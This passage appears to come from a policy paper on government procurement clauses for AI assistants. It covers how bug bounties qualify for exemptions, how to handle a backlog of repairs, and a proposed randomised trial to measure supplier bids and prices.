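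Besides matching the flaw types, the company should pass relevant reports to the agency within a day, allow the agency to rerun the attacks, and let researchers publish after an agreed time. Anthropic's model safety bounty would not meet the publication requirement because of its secrecy rules. A developer's bounty would rarely exempt a reseller, because it seldom covers what the reseller adds. To avoid granting exemptions for inactive bounties, the agency could ask each year for the number of valid reports, the amount paid and the typical time to repair.

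#### Matching testing to repair capacity

If researchers find ten valid flaws a month in the benefits assistant and the reseller can repair only six, the backlog reaches 24 after six months. The clause could let the reseller ask for a pause in rewards for minor flaws once the backlog passes 20. Serious flaws would still earn rewards, and the disclosure policy would still accept every report. The reseller should have to show that it is still repairing six flaws a month. Otherwise, it could qualify for the pause by making no repairs.

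#### Measuring the effect on suppliers

The disagreement about prices and departures is partly empirical, and GSA could help settle it with a trial. For a year, it could randomly choose which solicitations for similar AI assistants include a clause requiring suppliers to take part and which only invite them to. It would then compare the number of bids, the prices and the speed of repairs. If orders attract four bids on average, with a standard deviation of two, 100 orders in each group would give GSA an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of about 0.8 bids per order. Detecting smaller effects would require a longer trial, and GSA would have to check that suppliers weren't moving their bids to the orders without the clause.
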